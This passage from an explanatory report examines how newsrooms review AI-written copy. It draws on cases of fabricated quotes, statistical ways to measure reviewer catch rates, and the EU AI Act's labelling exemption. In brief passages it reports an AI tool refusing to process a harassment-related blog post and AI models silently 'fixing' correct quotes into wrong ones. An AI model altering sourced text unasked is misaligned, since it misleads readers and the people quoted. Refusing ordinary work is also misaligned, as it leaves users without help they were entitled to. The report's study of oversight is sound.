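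A reader questioned the quote the day after publication, replying to the bureau chief's post on the social network Bluesky that she had looked up Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the remark. The *Times* corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days later. Its spokesperson told Cyca that the correction took so long because the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly. Before the correction, the quote had also appeared in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

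In its editors' note, the *Times* blamed the reporter for not checking what the tool returned. The paper's spokesperson declined to tell Cyca which tool it was, or whether journalists may publish AI-generated text once they have checked it. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that when the paper reminded freelancers of its AI ban later that month, it said the reminder was unrelated to recent events. The known remedy is therefore a corrected article, which does not prevent more quotes of this kind.

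More rounds of review don't help if none of them includes opening the source. Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects people's sense of what is true, came out in May 2026. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, says the book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and admits that 26 of its quotes did not hold up. Harbinger (2026), in *Steven Rosenbaum*, the notes to a podcast interview with him, says that AI fabricated about 20 quotes and that some 30 people had worked on the book. Rosenbaum's higher count may include real quotes that the book credited to the wrong source.

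The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* describes several kinds of error in Rosenbaum's book. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotes attributed to one of her books were not in it. A quote from Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, was real, but she had said it in a radio interview, not in the book that Rosenbaum cited. A quote attributed to the philosopher Lee McIntyre started with his own words and continued with words he didn't recognize. He said that its ideas were consistent with his work, so even an editor who knew that work well would have had no reason to doubt the quote.

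Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude and disclosed this in his acknowledgments. According to AI Directory, he told the technology site Ars Technica that he had marked the notes that came from AI and that a fact-checker and copy editors had then reviewed them. If so, the reviewers could see which notes came from AI and still missed errors. Rosenbaum says people caught the obvious errors, such as links that didn't open, but missed some that read smoothly.

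He also writes that AI "fixed" some quotes during the editing. A quote could therefore have been correct in the first editorial round and wrong in the printed book. Someone has to check the text against the sources at least once after a model's last change.

Even a small check could have revealed the problem. Suppose the book contained 400 quotes, 26 of them faulty. Comparing 20 randomly chosen quotes with their sources would have had about a 75% chance of turning up at least one faulty quote, and a single invented quote is reason enough to check the rest. Instead, a *New York Times* reporter asked about the source of one quote within five days of publication. Rosenbaum took responsibility but denies that AI wrote the book. He paid for a page-by-page check and published a revised edition. The first edition had misquoted the journalist Kara Swisher, so he confirmed a new quote with her for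 the revision.

### Model text that people took for someone else's words

A reporter can also fail to check a quote because they don't realize that a model wrote it. In February 2026 Ars Technica published quotes that the software engineer Scott Shambaugh had never said. The reporter, Benj Edwards, covered AI for the site. Tobitt (2026) includes Edwards's account in *AI in journalism*, Press Gazette's running list of AI mistakes.

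Edwards was working while ill. He tried an experimental AI tool that was supposed to copy exact passages from Shambaugh's blog post into his notes. The tool refused to process the post because it described harassment, so Edwards pasted it into ChatGPT to find out why. His notes ended up containing paraphrases of Shambaugh's words, which he mistook for quotes and used without checking them against the post.

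Ars Technica retracted the article within two days and later fired Edwards. Its *Editor's Note* (2026) pointed out that the site already prohibited AI-generated material except as a clearly labelled demonstration. But a rule about publishing generated text does little to help a reporter who thinks he is quoting a person. Under the site's new rule, journalists may not use AI tools to extract or summarize anything that they then attribute to a named source. That covers note-taking, where this mix-up happened, but it also gives up a useful function, since these tools can quickly find a passage in a long document.

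An editor later in the process is even less likely to know that a model was involved. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* published a summer reading list that included nonexistent books. They had bought it from the syndication company King Features, which says the freelancer who compiled it used AI without disclosing this. The *Sun-Times* published the section containing the list without any review by its editorial team.

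Searching for the titles would have exposed the invented ones, even if the reviewer didn't know that AI was involved. A reviewer who knows that a model produced a text can look harder and has a better idea of what to look for, but a newsroom that checks facts only when it suspects AI will miss the undisclosed cases. The *Sun-Times* now requires licensed content to meet its own editorial standards.

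### Reporters who reviewed their own story and missed an error

The American newspaper chain McClatchy uses a program called the Content Scaling Agent to turn its journalists' stories into versions for different audiences. In April 2026 its *Sacramento Bee* used the program for an article on accusations of sexual assault against Eric Swalwell, a member of Congress who later resigned. CJR reports that one sentence conflated the experiences of different women who had accused him. The reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the new version before publication, as company policy requires, but missed the mistake.

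These reporters should have been well placed to review the text because they knew the story and had their own notes, much like the reporters who check summaries at *Bergens Tidende*. But knowing a story well can also make it harder to notice when a detail is attached to the wrong person, because the detail itself is familiar. A reviewer can catch such a mistake by reading the text once just to check who said or experienced what.

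CJR suggests that the extra work may have been the cause. McClatchy's reporters now have to search machine-written copy for errors they would never have made themselves. This is plausible, but CJR gives no figures for how long the reporters had or how many such versions they review, so it remains a guess that a lack of time was to blame.

McClatchy may also have made its reviewers less careful by telling them that the program "does not add, change, or invent facts". Reporters who believe this have little reason to compare every sentence with their notes, although the company relies on them to do so. There was already reason to doubt the assurance, because the *Bee*'s evening roundups, made with the same program, had mixed up days of the week.

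The company disputes that its reviewers missed a factual error. Greg Farmer, its executive vice president of local news, said the journalists had confirmed that the article was factual. According to Farmer, the *Bee* changed it shortly after publication because an editor thought it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. The two accounts differ on whether the sentence was false or ambiguous, but in a story about sexual assault, a reviewer should catch either problem because readers could attribute the statement to the wrong person.

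The *Bee* removed the line without publishing a correction, which CJR considers an apparent violation of McClatchy's policy. The company may have thought the line was merely unclear and so seen nothing to correct. But readers who had seen the first version never learned that it could have misled them.

### A product released after most of its scripts had failed

Testers at the *Washington Post* found an AI product's errors before the public did. In December 2025 the paper added "Your Personal Podcast" to its app. Listeners choose topics, a length and artificial hosts, and a model writes a script from the paper's journalism. *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025), a report for the news site Semafor, describes the company's internal tests, based on a summary someone shared with the site. In three rounds of testing, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed.

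Testers could only pass or fail a script, and the company had told them to fail it when in doubt, so those percentages don't mean that more than two-thirds of the scripts contained a false statement. But even if half of the scripts that failed in the best round should have passed, a third of all scripts would still have been unfit to publish. The company concluded in its review that more small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much.

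The product review team nevertheless recommended releasing the feature, labelling it as unfinished and working with the newsroom to fix the remaining problems. Within 48 hours of the release, staff had found invented and misattributed quotes, and passages that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's position, according to Tani (2025), in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*. Karen Pensiero, the newspaper's head of standards, called the errors "frustrating for all of us". One editor wrote that the *Post* should withdraw the tool immediately.

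A company spokesperson defended the release as normal product development, telling Tani that the feature was a beta, or test version, and that the company launches products only if they prove successful with customers. Software companies often work this way, but an invented quote does more harm in a test than a misplaced button, because it misleads the listener and misrepresents the person quoted. TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* reports that the *Post* did not drop the project.

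The Washington Post left the final check of its AI podcast to listeners. NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025) mentions a note in the app that advises them to "verify information" against the source material. People who listen while driving can't do that, and the podcast is of little use to anyone who has time to read the original articles.

The testers had already rejected most of the scripts but could not block the release, so telling reviewers to read more carefully would not have solved this problem. Editors also can't read every script when each listener gets a different one. The *Post* could have given its standards editor the power to stop a launch. It could also have had a model write one segment per story, had an editor check each segment, and let listeners choose among them. That would make the podcasts less personal, but the number of texts to review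 would depend on the number of stories, not listeners.

Politico sold subscribers a similar product, a tool that generates reports from its journalists' work. Its unionized staff complained that one report described lobbying by a fictional guild of basket weavers, according to Tani (2025), in *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*. MediaPost reports that Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, argued that the tool's reports could not be held to the usual editorial standard because the tool sits "outside the newsroom". That explains why no editor reviewed the reports, but it gives subscribers no reason to think they are accurate.

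### When the failed step stays unclear

The American news site The Daily Beast tried using AI to write its 150-word news summaries, which it calls "cheats". Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error got through despite the experiment's guardrails. The title attributes the failure to the AI, but The Daily Beast's AI Code commits the site to rigorous fact-checking, by rigorously trained journalists, of every use of AI in its journalism before publication.

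If the code applied to the cheats, either nobody did the required fact-check or somebody did it and missed the error. The policy and the published error are not enough to tell which happened, and the two failures need different remedies. A newsroom can prevent skipped checks by having its publishing software refuse any item that lacks a recorded approval. That would not help a reviewer who read the summary and approved it anyway. That reviewer may need more time or the source next to the text.

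The Danish newspaper *Politiken* gave enough detail about a similar mistake to trace it to two steps, the choice of AI tool and the failure to check its output. In May 2025 the paper published a fact box about an author that contained false claims about his prizes and books. Editor-in-chief Amalie Kestler explained that staff had used an open AI tool instead of the paper's own, which draws on its archive, and that nobody had checked the result.

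A byline isn't a reliable way to find out who reviewed an article either. In September 2026 Cleveland.com, where a reporter and a rewrite specialist are supposed to verify AI-written articles together, published a story under the name of Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter who was on her honeymoon. Durbin said she had neither written nor reviewed any of it. The site said it had added her byline by mistake and credited the story to its Express Desk instead. Someone else may well have checked the facts.

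### Which errors a better check would have stopped

The table sorts the cases by the main failure. Some involve more than one.

| Case | Main failure | Would careful comparison with the source have stopped it? | Change that fits the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* quote | The reporter did not return to the source | Yes | Reporters give editors the recording or document behind every quote |
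| Rosenbaum's book | Nobody reliably returned to the sources | Yes, if done after the last AI edit | A final check of every quote, with no AI editing afterwards |
| Ars Technica quotes | The reporter did not know the words came from a model | Yes | Journalists copy quotes directly from the source |
| *Sacramento Bee* article | Reviewers missed an error, possibly for lack of time | Probably | A separate check of who said what, time to do it, and no assurance that the program leaves facts alone |
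| *Washington Post* podcasts | Managers released the product despite failed tests | No, because nobody could read every script | An editor with power to stop the launch, or segments that editors check in advance |
| Summer reading list | The newspaper bypassed its reviewers | Yes, but no editor reviewed it | Review of licensed content before it enters the paper |
| Daily Beast summary | Unclear | Depends on what the error was | First establish whether anybody did the check |

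Careful comparison with the source would have stopped most of these errors, but not all of them are best fixed by changing what the individual reviewer does. The *Times* reporter could have opened a link, but her editors also needed a rule requiring her to show them the source, because without one they could not have known that she hadn't opened it. Newsrooms that respond only by disciplining someone leave such gaps open. Of the outlets in the table, Ars Technica both dismissed its reporter and changed the step that had failed.

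The *Bee* case gives the weakest reason to change the process. Its reviewers knew that AI had written the text, had the source and had reported the story. If they also had enough time, this was the kind of ordinary miss that experiments measure. Any newsroom that catches less than 100% of errors will publish some this way.

### What such cases cannot measure

These cases include only errors that somebody discovered. They don't show how many errors reviewers caught before publication or how many published errors went unnoticed. Calculating an error rate also requires the number of items published. For example, The Washington Times (2025) reported that by late March 2025 Bloomberg had removed AI summaries from at least 20 articles since January. The known error rate would be at least 2% if Bloomberg had published 1,000 summaries in that time, or at least 0.2% if it had published 10,000.

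A newsroom can measure how many of its published articles need correction by rechecking all of them, as the technology site CNET did in January 2023. CNET had published 77 financial explainers written with an AI program and edited by its staff. After one was criticized for factual errors, the editors audited all 77 and corrected 41, or 53%. The editor-in-chief said that only a small number needed substantial correction and that several others had minor faults, such as incomplete company names. The program is now very old, and the 53% doesn't measure what share of errors the editors caught before publication.

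The Dutch journalist Menno van den Bos did a similar count of blog posts by Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland. CJR reports that 15 of 53 posts, or 28%, contained AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotes. Vandermeersch explained that he had summarized reports with AI tools and then worked from the summaries. Like CNET's 53%, this percentage is weak evidence about other writers, since people tend to audit work that already looks suspicious.

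The kinds of error that get discovered are also unlikely to be typical. Invented quotes dominate these cases, partly because the person named can deny the quote and readers can search for it, whereas outsiders rarely notice an omission. A newsroom that designed its review around published scandals would check quotes thoroughly but could still miss the omissions and unsupported interpretations that researchers find when they compare whole texts with their sources.

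Most explanations of these errors come from people with their own interests to protect. An outlet may prefer to blame one reporter, a reporter may prefer to blame the tool, and a union that opposes the tool may emphasize its worst output. Saved drafts, prompts and approval times would let an outsider test these accounts. Without them, an outsider cannot tell, for instance, whether the *Bee*'s reporters compared the disputed sentence with their notes or only read it.

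## Testing and maintaining the review process

To measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, a newsroom has to find out how many they missed. It can plant errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers find, have two people review the same drafts separately, or audit articles after publication.

### Planted errors

If an editor plants 40 errors in drafts over two months and reviewers find 30, the catch rate is 75%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 59% to 87%.

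The drafts also contain the model's own errors. If reviewers found 45 of those and caught them at the same rate, there were about 45 / 0.75 = 60, and reviewers missed about 15. At the two ends of the interval, they would have missed about 7 or about 31.

This estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. Suppose reviewers found 27 of 30 planted wrong figures but only three of ten planted omissions. If the 45 real errors they found were 36 wrong figures and nine omissions, the drafts contained about 36 / 0.9 = 40 wrong figures and 9 / 0.3 = 30 omissions. Reviewers therefore missed about 25 real errors, not the 15 first estimated. The editor should calculate a separate rate for each kind of error, although a rate based on ten planted omissions is very rough.

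Errors planted to test reviewers can easily be too obvious. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found the first set so easily that Litvak had to make harder ones, partly by deleting important passages. Seven of the final 100 were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. Human reviewers may struggle with other things, but a test without omissions would probably overstate how well they perform too.

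A newsroom's own mistakes are a good source of realistic errors for testing reviewers. An editor can take an old draft, restore an error that the model made and a reviewer corrected, and give the draft to a reviewer who hasn't seen it. These errors are a little too easy to catch, because somebody caught them once, so the editor should also include some that reached publication.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert when real ones are rare. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) describes airport software that adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they missed one. Planted errors could give newsroom reviewers the same feedback. But if they are frequent, the test may overestimate how well reviewers do on an ordinary day. Planting one error a day among 20 summaries would produce 40 in eight working weeks.

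At that pace, a newsroom can notice a large drop in its catch rate but not a slow decline. Reliably detecting a fall from 75% to 50% takes about 55 planted errors before the change and 55 after it. Detecting a fall from 75% to 65% takes about 330 before and 330 after.

### Keeping planted errors out of print

The safest way to test reviewers with planted errors is to publish a different copy from the one they review. The editor saves the original draft, plants the error in a duplicate and gives the reviewer the duplicate. The editor then transfers the reviewer's other corrections to the original and publishes only that version. Removing the planted error from the test copy and publishing that copy is riskier, because the reviewer may have half-corrected the error or moved it to another paragraph.

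The publishing software should block any test copy from being published. The editor should also record the exact false wording so that a second person can search the final text for it before sign-off. If the editor tested reviewers by deleting a sentence, the second person checks that it has been restored.

Some material is unsuitable for tests. Breaking news leaves no time to swap copies, and a planted error in a shared transcript could end up in a colleague's story. Reviewers should know that tests take place but not when, and they should report a suspected error to the editor before contacting anyone outside the newsroom. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) similarly recommends planting anomalies only where this does not affect the public or make the reviewers' work worse.

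### Comparing two reviewers

Two people can estimate how many errors they missed without planting any. They check the same drafts, and neither sees the other's corrections. Suppose Ana finds 12 errors, Ben finds 10, and six are on both lists. Ana found six of Ben's ten, which suggests that she catches 60%. If her 12 errors are 60% of the total, there are 20. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, gives the general formula:

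total errors = first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors / shared errors = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so they missed about four of the 20.

With numbers this small, one more or one fewer shared error changes the estimate considerably. If the lists shared five errors, the estimate would be seven missed, and if they shared seven, it would be two. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* notes that the formula gives no answer if the lists share no errors. A newsroom should pool several weeks of drafts before using the formula.

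The formula also requires that Ben's chance of noticing an error doesn't depend on whether Ana noticed it. Polya calls this "an essential assumption", and it rarely holds. Suppose the drafts also contain ten omissions that neither reviewer thinks to look for. Their lists stay the same, so the formula still gives four missed errors, when the real number is 14.

The estimate is too optimistic even if each error has some chance of being found. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, written for volunteers who proofread digitized books, explains that the formula underestimates the remaining errors when some are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 20 easy errors and 20 hard ones, and each reviewer catches 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each reviewer finds 20 errors, and about 14, mostly easy ones, are on both lists. The formula suggests that both missed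 about three errors, when they both missed about 14.

The test can make the review look worse than it is if the reviewers have different jobs. A reporter who checks quotes and an editor who looks for gaps will find few of the same errors, even if together they miss almost none. Both therefore have to do the whole check during the test. They also have to work in parallel, because an editor who receives the reporter's corrected version can't find the errors the reporter has already removed.

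### Random audits after publication

An audit measures the errors that reached readers. Someone who did not work on the articles checks a random sample of them against their sources. Suppose a newsroom publishes 400 AI-assisted items in a month, its reviewers corrected 45 errors in them, and an audit of 100 items finds four more. That suggests about 16 errors remained in all 400, for a catch rate of 45 / (45 + 16), or 74%. The estimate is very uncertain, because four errors in 100 items are compatible with a catch rate from about 53% to 91%. The auditor will also miss some errors, so the true rate is probably lower than the estimate.

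At five minutes an item, this audit takes more than eight hours. The EDPS gives 10% as an example of the share of decisions to sample, but the number of items matters more than the percentage. At that rate, a newsroom that publishes 200 items a month would check only 20, and could easily find no faulty items even if 5% of its output were faulty. It would do better to combine samples from several months.

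An audit's main drawback is that it comes too late to protect the first readers, although the newsroom can still correct the articles. EDPS also warns that errors outside the sample stay hidden, and suggests checking a larger share of high-risk cases. A newsroom could audit every court report and one football report in 20, as long as it weights the results when calculating an overall error rate.

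A newsroom should decide what result would be acceptable before it tests its review process, because without a target it is tempting to declare any result good enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem, so there is no standard for what share of errors reviewers should catch. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, recommends documenting the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the tolerance.

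### Retesting when the model or the facts change

A test measures a model at one point in time, and a newsroom may not know when the model changes. Litvak notes that companies update some models without changing the name, and that the two commercial review tools in the experiment showed no version number. A newsroom should therefore test at regular intervals as well as after an announced update. It can run the same source documents through the tool each month and have people count the errors.

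Some variation between samples is normal. If one draft in ten usually contains an error, a sample of 100 will contain between 5 and 16 faulty drafts about 95% of the time, so a count of 12 is no reason for alarm, but a count of 20 is.

The newsroom also has to retest its reviewers when it changes models, because a new model may make fewer errors but ones that are harder to catch. Planted errors help explain a change in the number of corrections. If reviewers suddenly correct half as many errors but still find 75% of the planted ones, the model has probably improved, whereas a drop to 40% probably means the reviewers have become less careful.

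Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, tests its WhatsApp chatbot, ChatMigrante, every two weeks. The bot answers questions about immigration. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *ChatMigrante*, it draws on the organisation's articles and official sources, which staff keep up to date. Immigration rules change often, so an answer can become wrong even if the model doesn't change. Factchequeado also negotiated regular automated tests with the company that built the bot, according to the Reuters Institute.

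Periodic testing replaces the review of individual answers because users expect an immediate reply. Factchequeado says its WhatsApp chatbot has given more than 23,000 answers. If staff checked 100 random answers and found no mistakes, up to 3% of all answers, or about 690, could still be wrong. Fortnightly tests can limit how long a new fault lasts, but only if the test questions reveal it.

### Patterns across thousands of outputs

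The BBC's James Fletcher cited the overuse of male pronouns in translations as an example of a bias that shows only at scale. Suppose a source language has one word for "he" and "she", and half the people in the articles are women. A reviewer who reads 20 translations and sees "he" in 12 of them has no reason to object, since chance could easily produce that. In 10,000 translations, chance would move the share of "he" only about one percentage point from 50%, so a share of 60% would be clear evidence of bias.

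Omissions can also form patterns that no reviewer could find in a single text. A 150-word summary may reasonably leave out a politician's reply to an accusation, but the newsroom has a problem if a model keeps the reply in 80% of summaries about one party and 65% of those about another. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, told the Reuters Institute that a person should look for patterns across the output as well as check individual cases. He expects this to become more necessary as AI improves and newsrooms rely on it more.

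The argument is sound, though neither man gave figures for a bias found this way. A pattern also needs a baseline. If 70% of the ministers in the original articles are men, "he" should appear more often than "she", and the newspaper's human writers may drop one party's replies as often as the model does. An analyst who tests 20 possible biases at the usual 5% threshold will on average find one by chance, so a surprising result needs to be confirmed in a new batch. The people or model labelling the texts can also make errors, so a batch check needs its own evaluation set.

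When a pattern is real, the remedy is usually to change the prompt or the tool, because correcting a few of the 10,000 texts would leave the bias in place.

### Limiting the load on each reviewer

Scroll, which has 21 to 50 staff according to JournalismAI's *Scroll*, limits how much reviewing its staff do. Sannuta Raghu, its head of AI product, told the Reuters Institute that staff now take a "fine-tooth comb" to material they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing. The site has also built a tool that turns one article into several formats, and each additional format can mean another item to check.

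Scroll has not said what its limit is, or whether reviewers have caught more errors since it introduced one. Another newsroom could set its own by planting errors at different times of the day. If reviewers find 80% of them in their first hour and 50% in their third, two hours is a sensible maximum. The limit should be set in minutes rather than items, because one long article can take as much work as ten summaries.

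EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during a review, and rest periods after demanding decisions. It also suggests rotating people between tasks so that they don't approve things out of habit. It gives no measurements of how much any of this helps. In journalism, rotation can slow checking, since a reporter who knows the story can check it faster than a newcomer. Moving someone from reviewing to reporting for an hour keeps that advantage better than giving them a subject they don't know.

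### Tested ways to improve attention

Requiring people to write down their reasons is among the measures with the best evidence. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had 129 students write short research proposals and gave each of them eight AI suggestions for improvement, four sound and four with flaws such as an invented theory with fictitious references. Half of the students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the others also had to write a brief reason. Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the rest. They also accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, but that difference could be due to chance.

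Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for eight decisions was 297 seconds when they gave reasons, compared with 121 seconds when they did not, a difference of 22 seconds per suggestion. At that rate, giving reasons would add nearly four minutes to the review of an item with ten claims, about as long as a reporter at *Bergens Tidende* needs to write a summary by hand. A newsroom could ask for reasons only for quotes, accusations and main figures.

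Many students also wrote empty reasons, such as "worth adding". Asking for the supporting source passage instead should work better, but Tao and colleagues did not test this. They required a reason for both accepting and rejecting. When Beck and colleagues required extra work only for rejections, people accepted more wrong figures.

Marking likely errors and listing missing points can help reviewers catch omissions. In an experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture, 140 business researchers turned ChatGPT output into company profiles (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*). One group received plain text. A second saw likely errors in colour and a list of missing points below the text, and a third also saw which statements were probably correct. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that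 the plain-text group detected 17% of the omissions, the second group 54% and the third 48%. The plain-text group also missed 31% more errors than the others in the first task and 10% more in the second.

Marking only errors and omissions added no statistically significant time, but marking correct statements as well made the tasks take 43% and 61% longer than with plain text. People had helped to prepare the highlights for a tool that did not yet exist, so the experiment shows what good highlights can do but not how well software produces them. Participants overlooked nearly half of the omissions even when they had a list of missing points. They also felt no more aware of AI errors than the group without highlights.

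The evidence is weaker for general questions meant to make people stop and think. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to judge AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, including a news summary. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. Before giving a final judgement, some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

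People asked to look for assumptions judged the output more accurately than those asked to consider a changed step, but not significantly better than those given no question. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group did worse than the group given no question. Asking both questions brought no clear benefit either. The groups reported similar mental effort, so the questions seem to add little work, but a newsroom has little reason to expect much from them.

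Checklists, long used in medicine and aviation, may have the same weakness if their questions are too general. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people supervised an AI programmer. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault. A reviewer can tick off "Have you checked the facts?" without looking at the source, but has to open the recording to answer "At what minute of the recording does the speaker say this?"

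The table separates measures with experimental results from those that rest on recommendation or practice. None of the experiments involved working editors checking news.

| Measure | Basis | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason for every decision | Experiment with students | Flawed suggestions accepted: 41% instead of 65% | About 22 seconds per decision |
| Highlighted errors and omissions | Experiment with business researchers | Omissions detected: 54% instead of 17% | No significant extra time for the reviewer, but somebody has to produce accurate highlights |
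| Question about assumptions | Experiment with online participants | No reliable gain over no question | No significant extra mental effort |
| Immediate feedback and a reward | Experiment with puzzles | Wrong AI answers rejected: 42% instead of 20% | 20 cents per correct answer, and somebody has to know the answer |
| Planted errors to keep reviewers alert | Recommended; used in airport screening | No figure for news review | Staff time, and a risk of publishing one |
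| Limit on review work | Recommended; used at Scroll | No figure published | Less AI-assisted output |
| Rotation between tasks | Recommended | No figure given | Reviewers may know less about the subject |
| Checklist that asks for specific evidence | Inferred from the study of generic checks | Not measured there | A little time per item |

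## Recording the review and meeting legal requirements

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required publishers in the European Union to label text that an AI system generated or altered if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They may leave off the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption gives publishers a legal reason to have people check AI drafts, but the article doesn't require review, and a publisher can put out text that nobody has read as long as it carries a label.

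The rule applies to drafts but not to bulk analysis. If a model sorts 30,000 emails and a reporter writes the story, the model did not generate the published text.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), adopted on 20 July, explain how the Commission reads the article. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the law means. The guidelines describe public interest broadly enough to include most news, from politics, courts and health to any economic or cultural development that people might debate. One example is a newspaper website's AI summary of a story about a town council's decision. A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it falls outside the rule.

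The publisher, not the individual journalist, has this duty. Publishers outside the EU must also comply if they direct or authorise distribution there, so an American newspaper that sells subscriptions in Europe is probably subject to the rule. Who must label text that a newspaper buys, such as the summer reading list that King Features supplied to the *Chicago Sun-Times*, is less clear. The guidelines exempt companies that only pass on other people's AI content, but a newspaper that selects and prints a section is arguably doing more than passing it on.

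### What counts as human review

Paragraphs 133 to 138 of the guidelines explain the exception. It applies only if a publisher both reviews the text and has someone who holds editorial responsibility.

For the first condition, the European Commission defines human review as a "deliberate examination of the substance" by people who know the subject and can exercise professional judgement. This review must at least include checking the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power. Spell-checking, automated review, quick approval without real engagement and merely having an editorial policy don't count.

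A substantive change by AI after sign-off cancels the exception. The AI-altered quotes in Rosenbaum's book show why such a rule is needed.

Under the second condition, an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. The publisher should make their name and contact details easy to find, for example in the website's legal notice.

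The guidelines don't require reviewers to catch a set share of errors or spend a minimum amount of time on a text. A text can qualify for the exception only if somebody seriously checked it, whether or not it contains errors.

### Four cases

Suppose the city with the bus contract is in the EU, and its newspaper publishes four AI-written items about the auditor's report without a label. The newspaper names its publisher and editor-in-chief on its website, so it meets the second condition.

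| Item | What people did | Label needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Checked summary | A reporter compared it with the report and corrected "nine of 212"; an editor approved it | No |
| Spell-checked draft | An editor fixed three typing errors without opening the report | Yes |
| Draft approved by another model | A second model compared it with the report; an editor read it for grammar | Yes |
| Headline rewritten after sign-off | A reporter and an editor checked the article and its headline; AI then wrote a new headline | Yes, if the change is substantive and nobody reviews it |

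The third item needs a label even if the second model catches more errors than an editor would, because the law requires the reviewer to be a person. The guidelines give almost the same example.

The fourth case depends on what the AI changed. Suppose the approved headline was "Nine bus invoices lacked route logs, auditors find", and a tool that optimises headlines for search engines turned it into "Bus company billed city for missing trips". The new headline makes an accusation that the auditors did not make, so the change is clearly substantive, whereas removing a comma would not be. A shorter headline with the same meaning is harder to classify, because the guidelines also mention AI that reformulates a text. It is also unclear whether the newspaper would have to label the whole article or only the headline. Reviewing the new headline avoids both questions and takes less than a minute,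 but a tool that keeps rewriting headlines on a live website would require a new review each time.

Two newsroom practices are harder to judge. A newsroom that reviews only a sample of its AI summaries should expect to label the rest, because the exception applies only to text that somebody has reviewed. At Reuters, a journalist may have only a second or two to approve an alert. Comparing the alert's one figure with the source passage checks the facts, but an authority could call that review cursory.

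A publisher that wrongly omits a label risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a local publisher with a turnover of €5 million could pay at most €150,000. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority.

### What the Code of Practice asks publishers to document

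A publisher can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in June 2026. The Commission has confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose, and about 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signing is voluntary, but those that don't sign have to show that their own measures are sufficient and, according to the guidelines, should expect more requests for information.

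Under the code, publishers without established editorial procedures have to document who holds editorial responsibility, including name, role and contact details, and provide an overview of the staff and procedures that ensure review before publication. They don't have to record the review of each text. News organisations that already follow editorial standards and come under media regulation or self-regulation may rely on their existing review procedures (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

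The first draft of the code would also have required the date of approval and a reference to the final version of the content. In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act*, the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists called this an "unacceptable formalisation and documentation obligation". They argued that if publishers needed such records to use a journalistic exemption, the state could indirectly supervise editorial decisions, which would conflict with the constitutional protection of the press in both countries. They proposed that authorities presume editorial control at outlets that already bear legal responsibility for what they publish.

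The unions also argued that existing press ethics and legal responsibility already reduce the risk of harm. That is a weak reason to assume review took place, since newspapers with editors and ethics codes have printed invented quotes. The concern about state supervision is more serious, because an authority that can ask why an editor approved a particular article could use that power against a newspaper it dislikes. The final code dropped the two disputed items and protects editorial independence and journalistic sources, although it is unclear how much the unions' letter contributed.

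Under this compromise, a publisher can follow the code without keeping any evidence that a person reviewed a particular article, so outsiders may be unable to check. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that signing the code does not guarantee compliance and that much will depend on how national authorities assess it.

### What a record can prove

Even a complete record may not prove that the reviewer seriously checked the text. If the log contains only "Approved, 16:40", an editor who compared every sentence with the source leaves the same entry as one who clicked without reading, although only the first editor's work counts as review under the guidelines.

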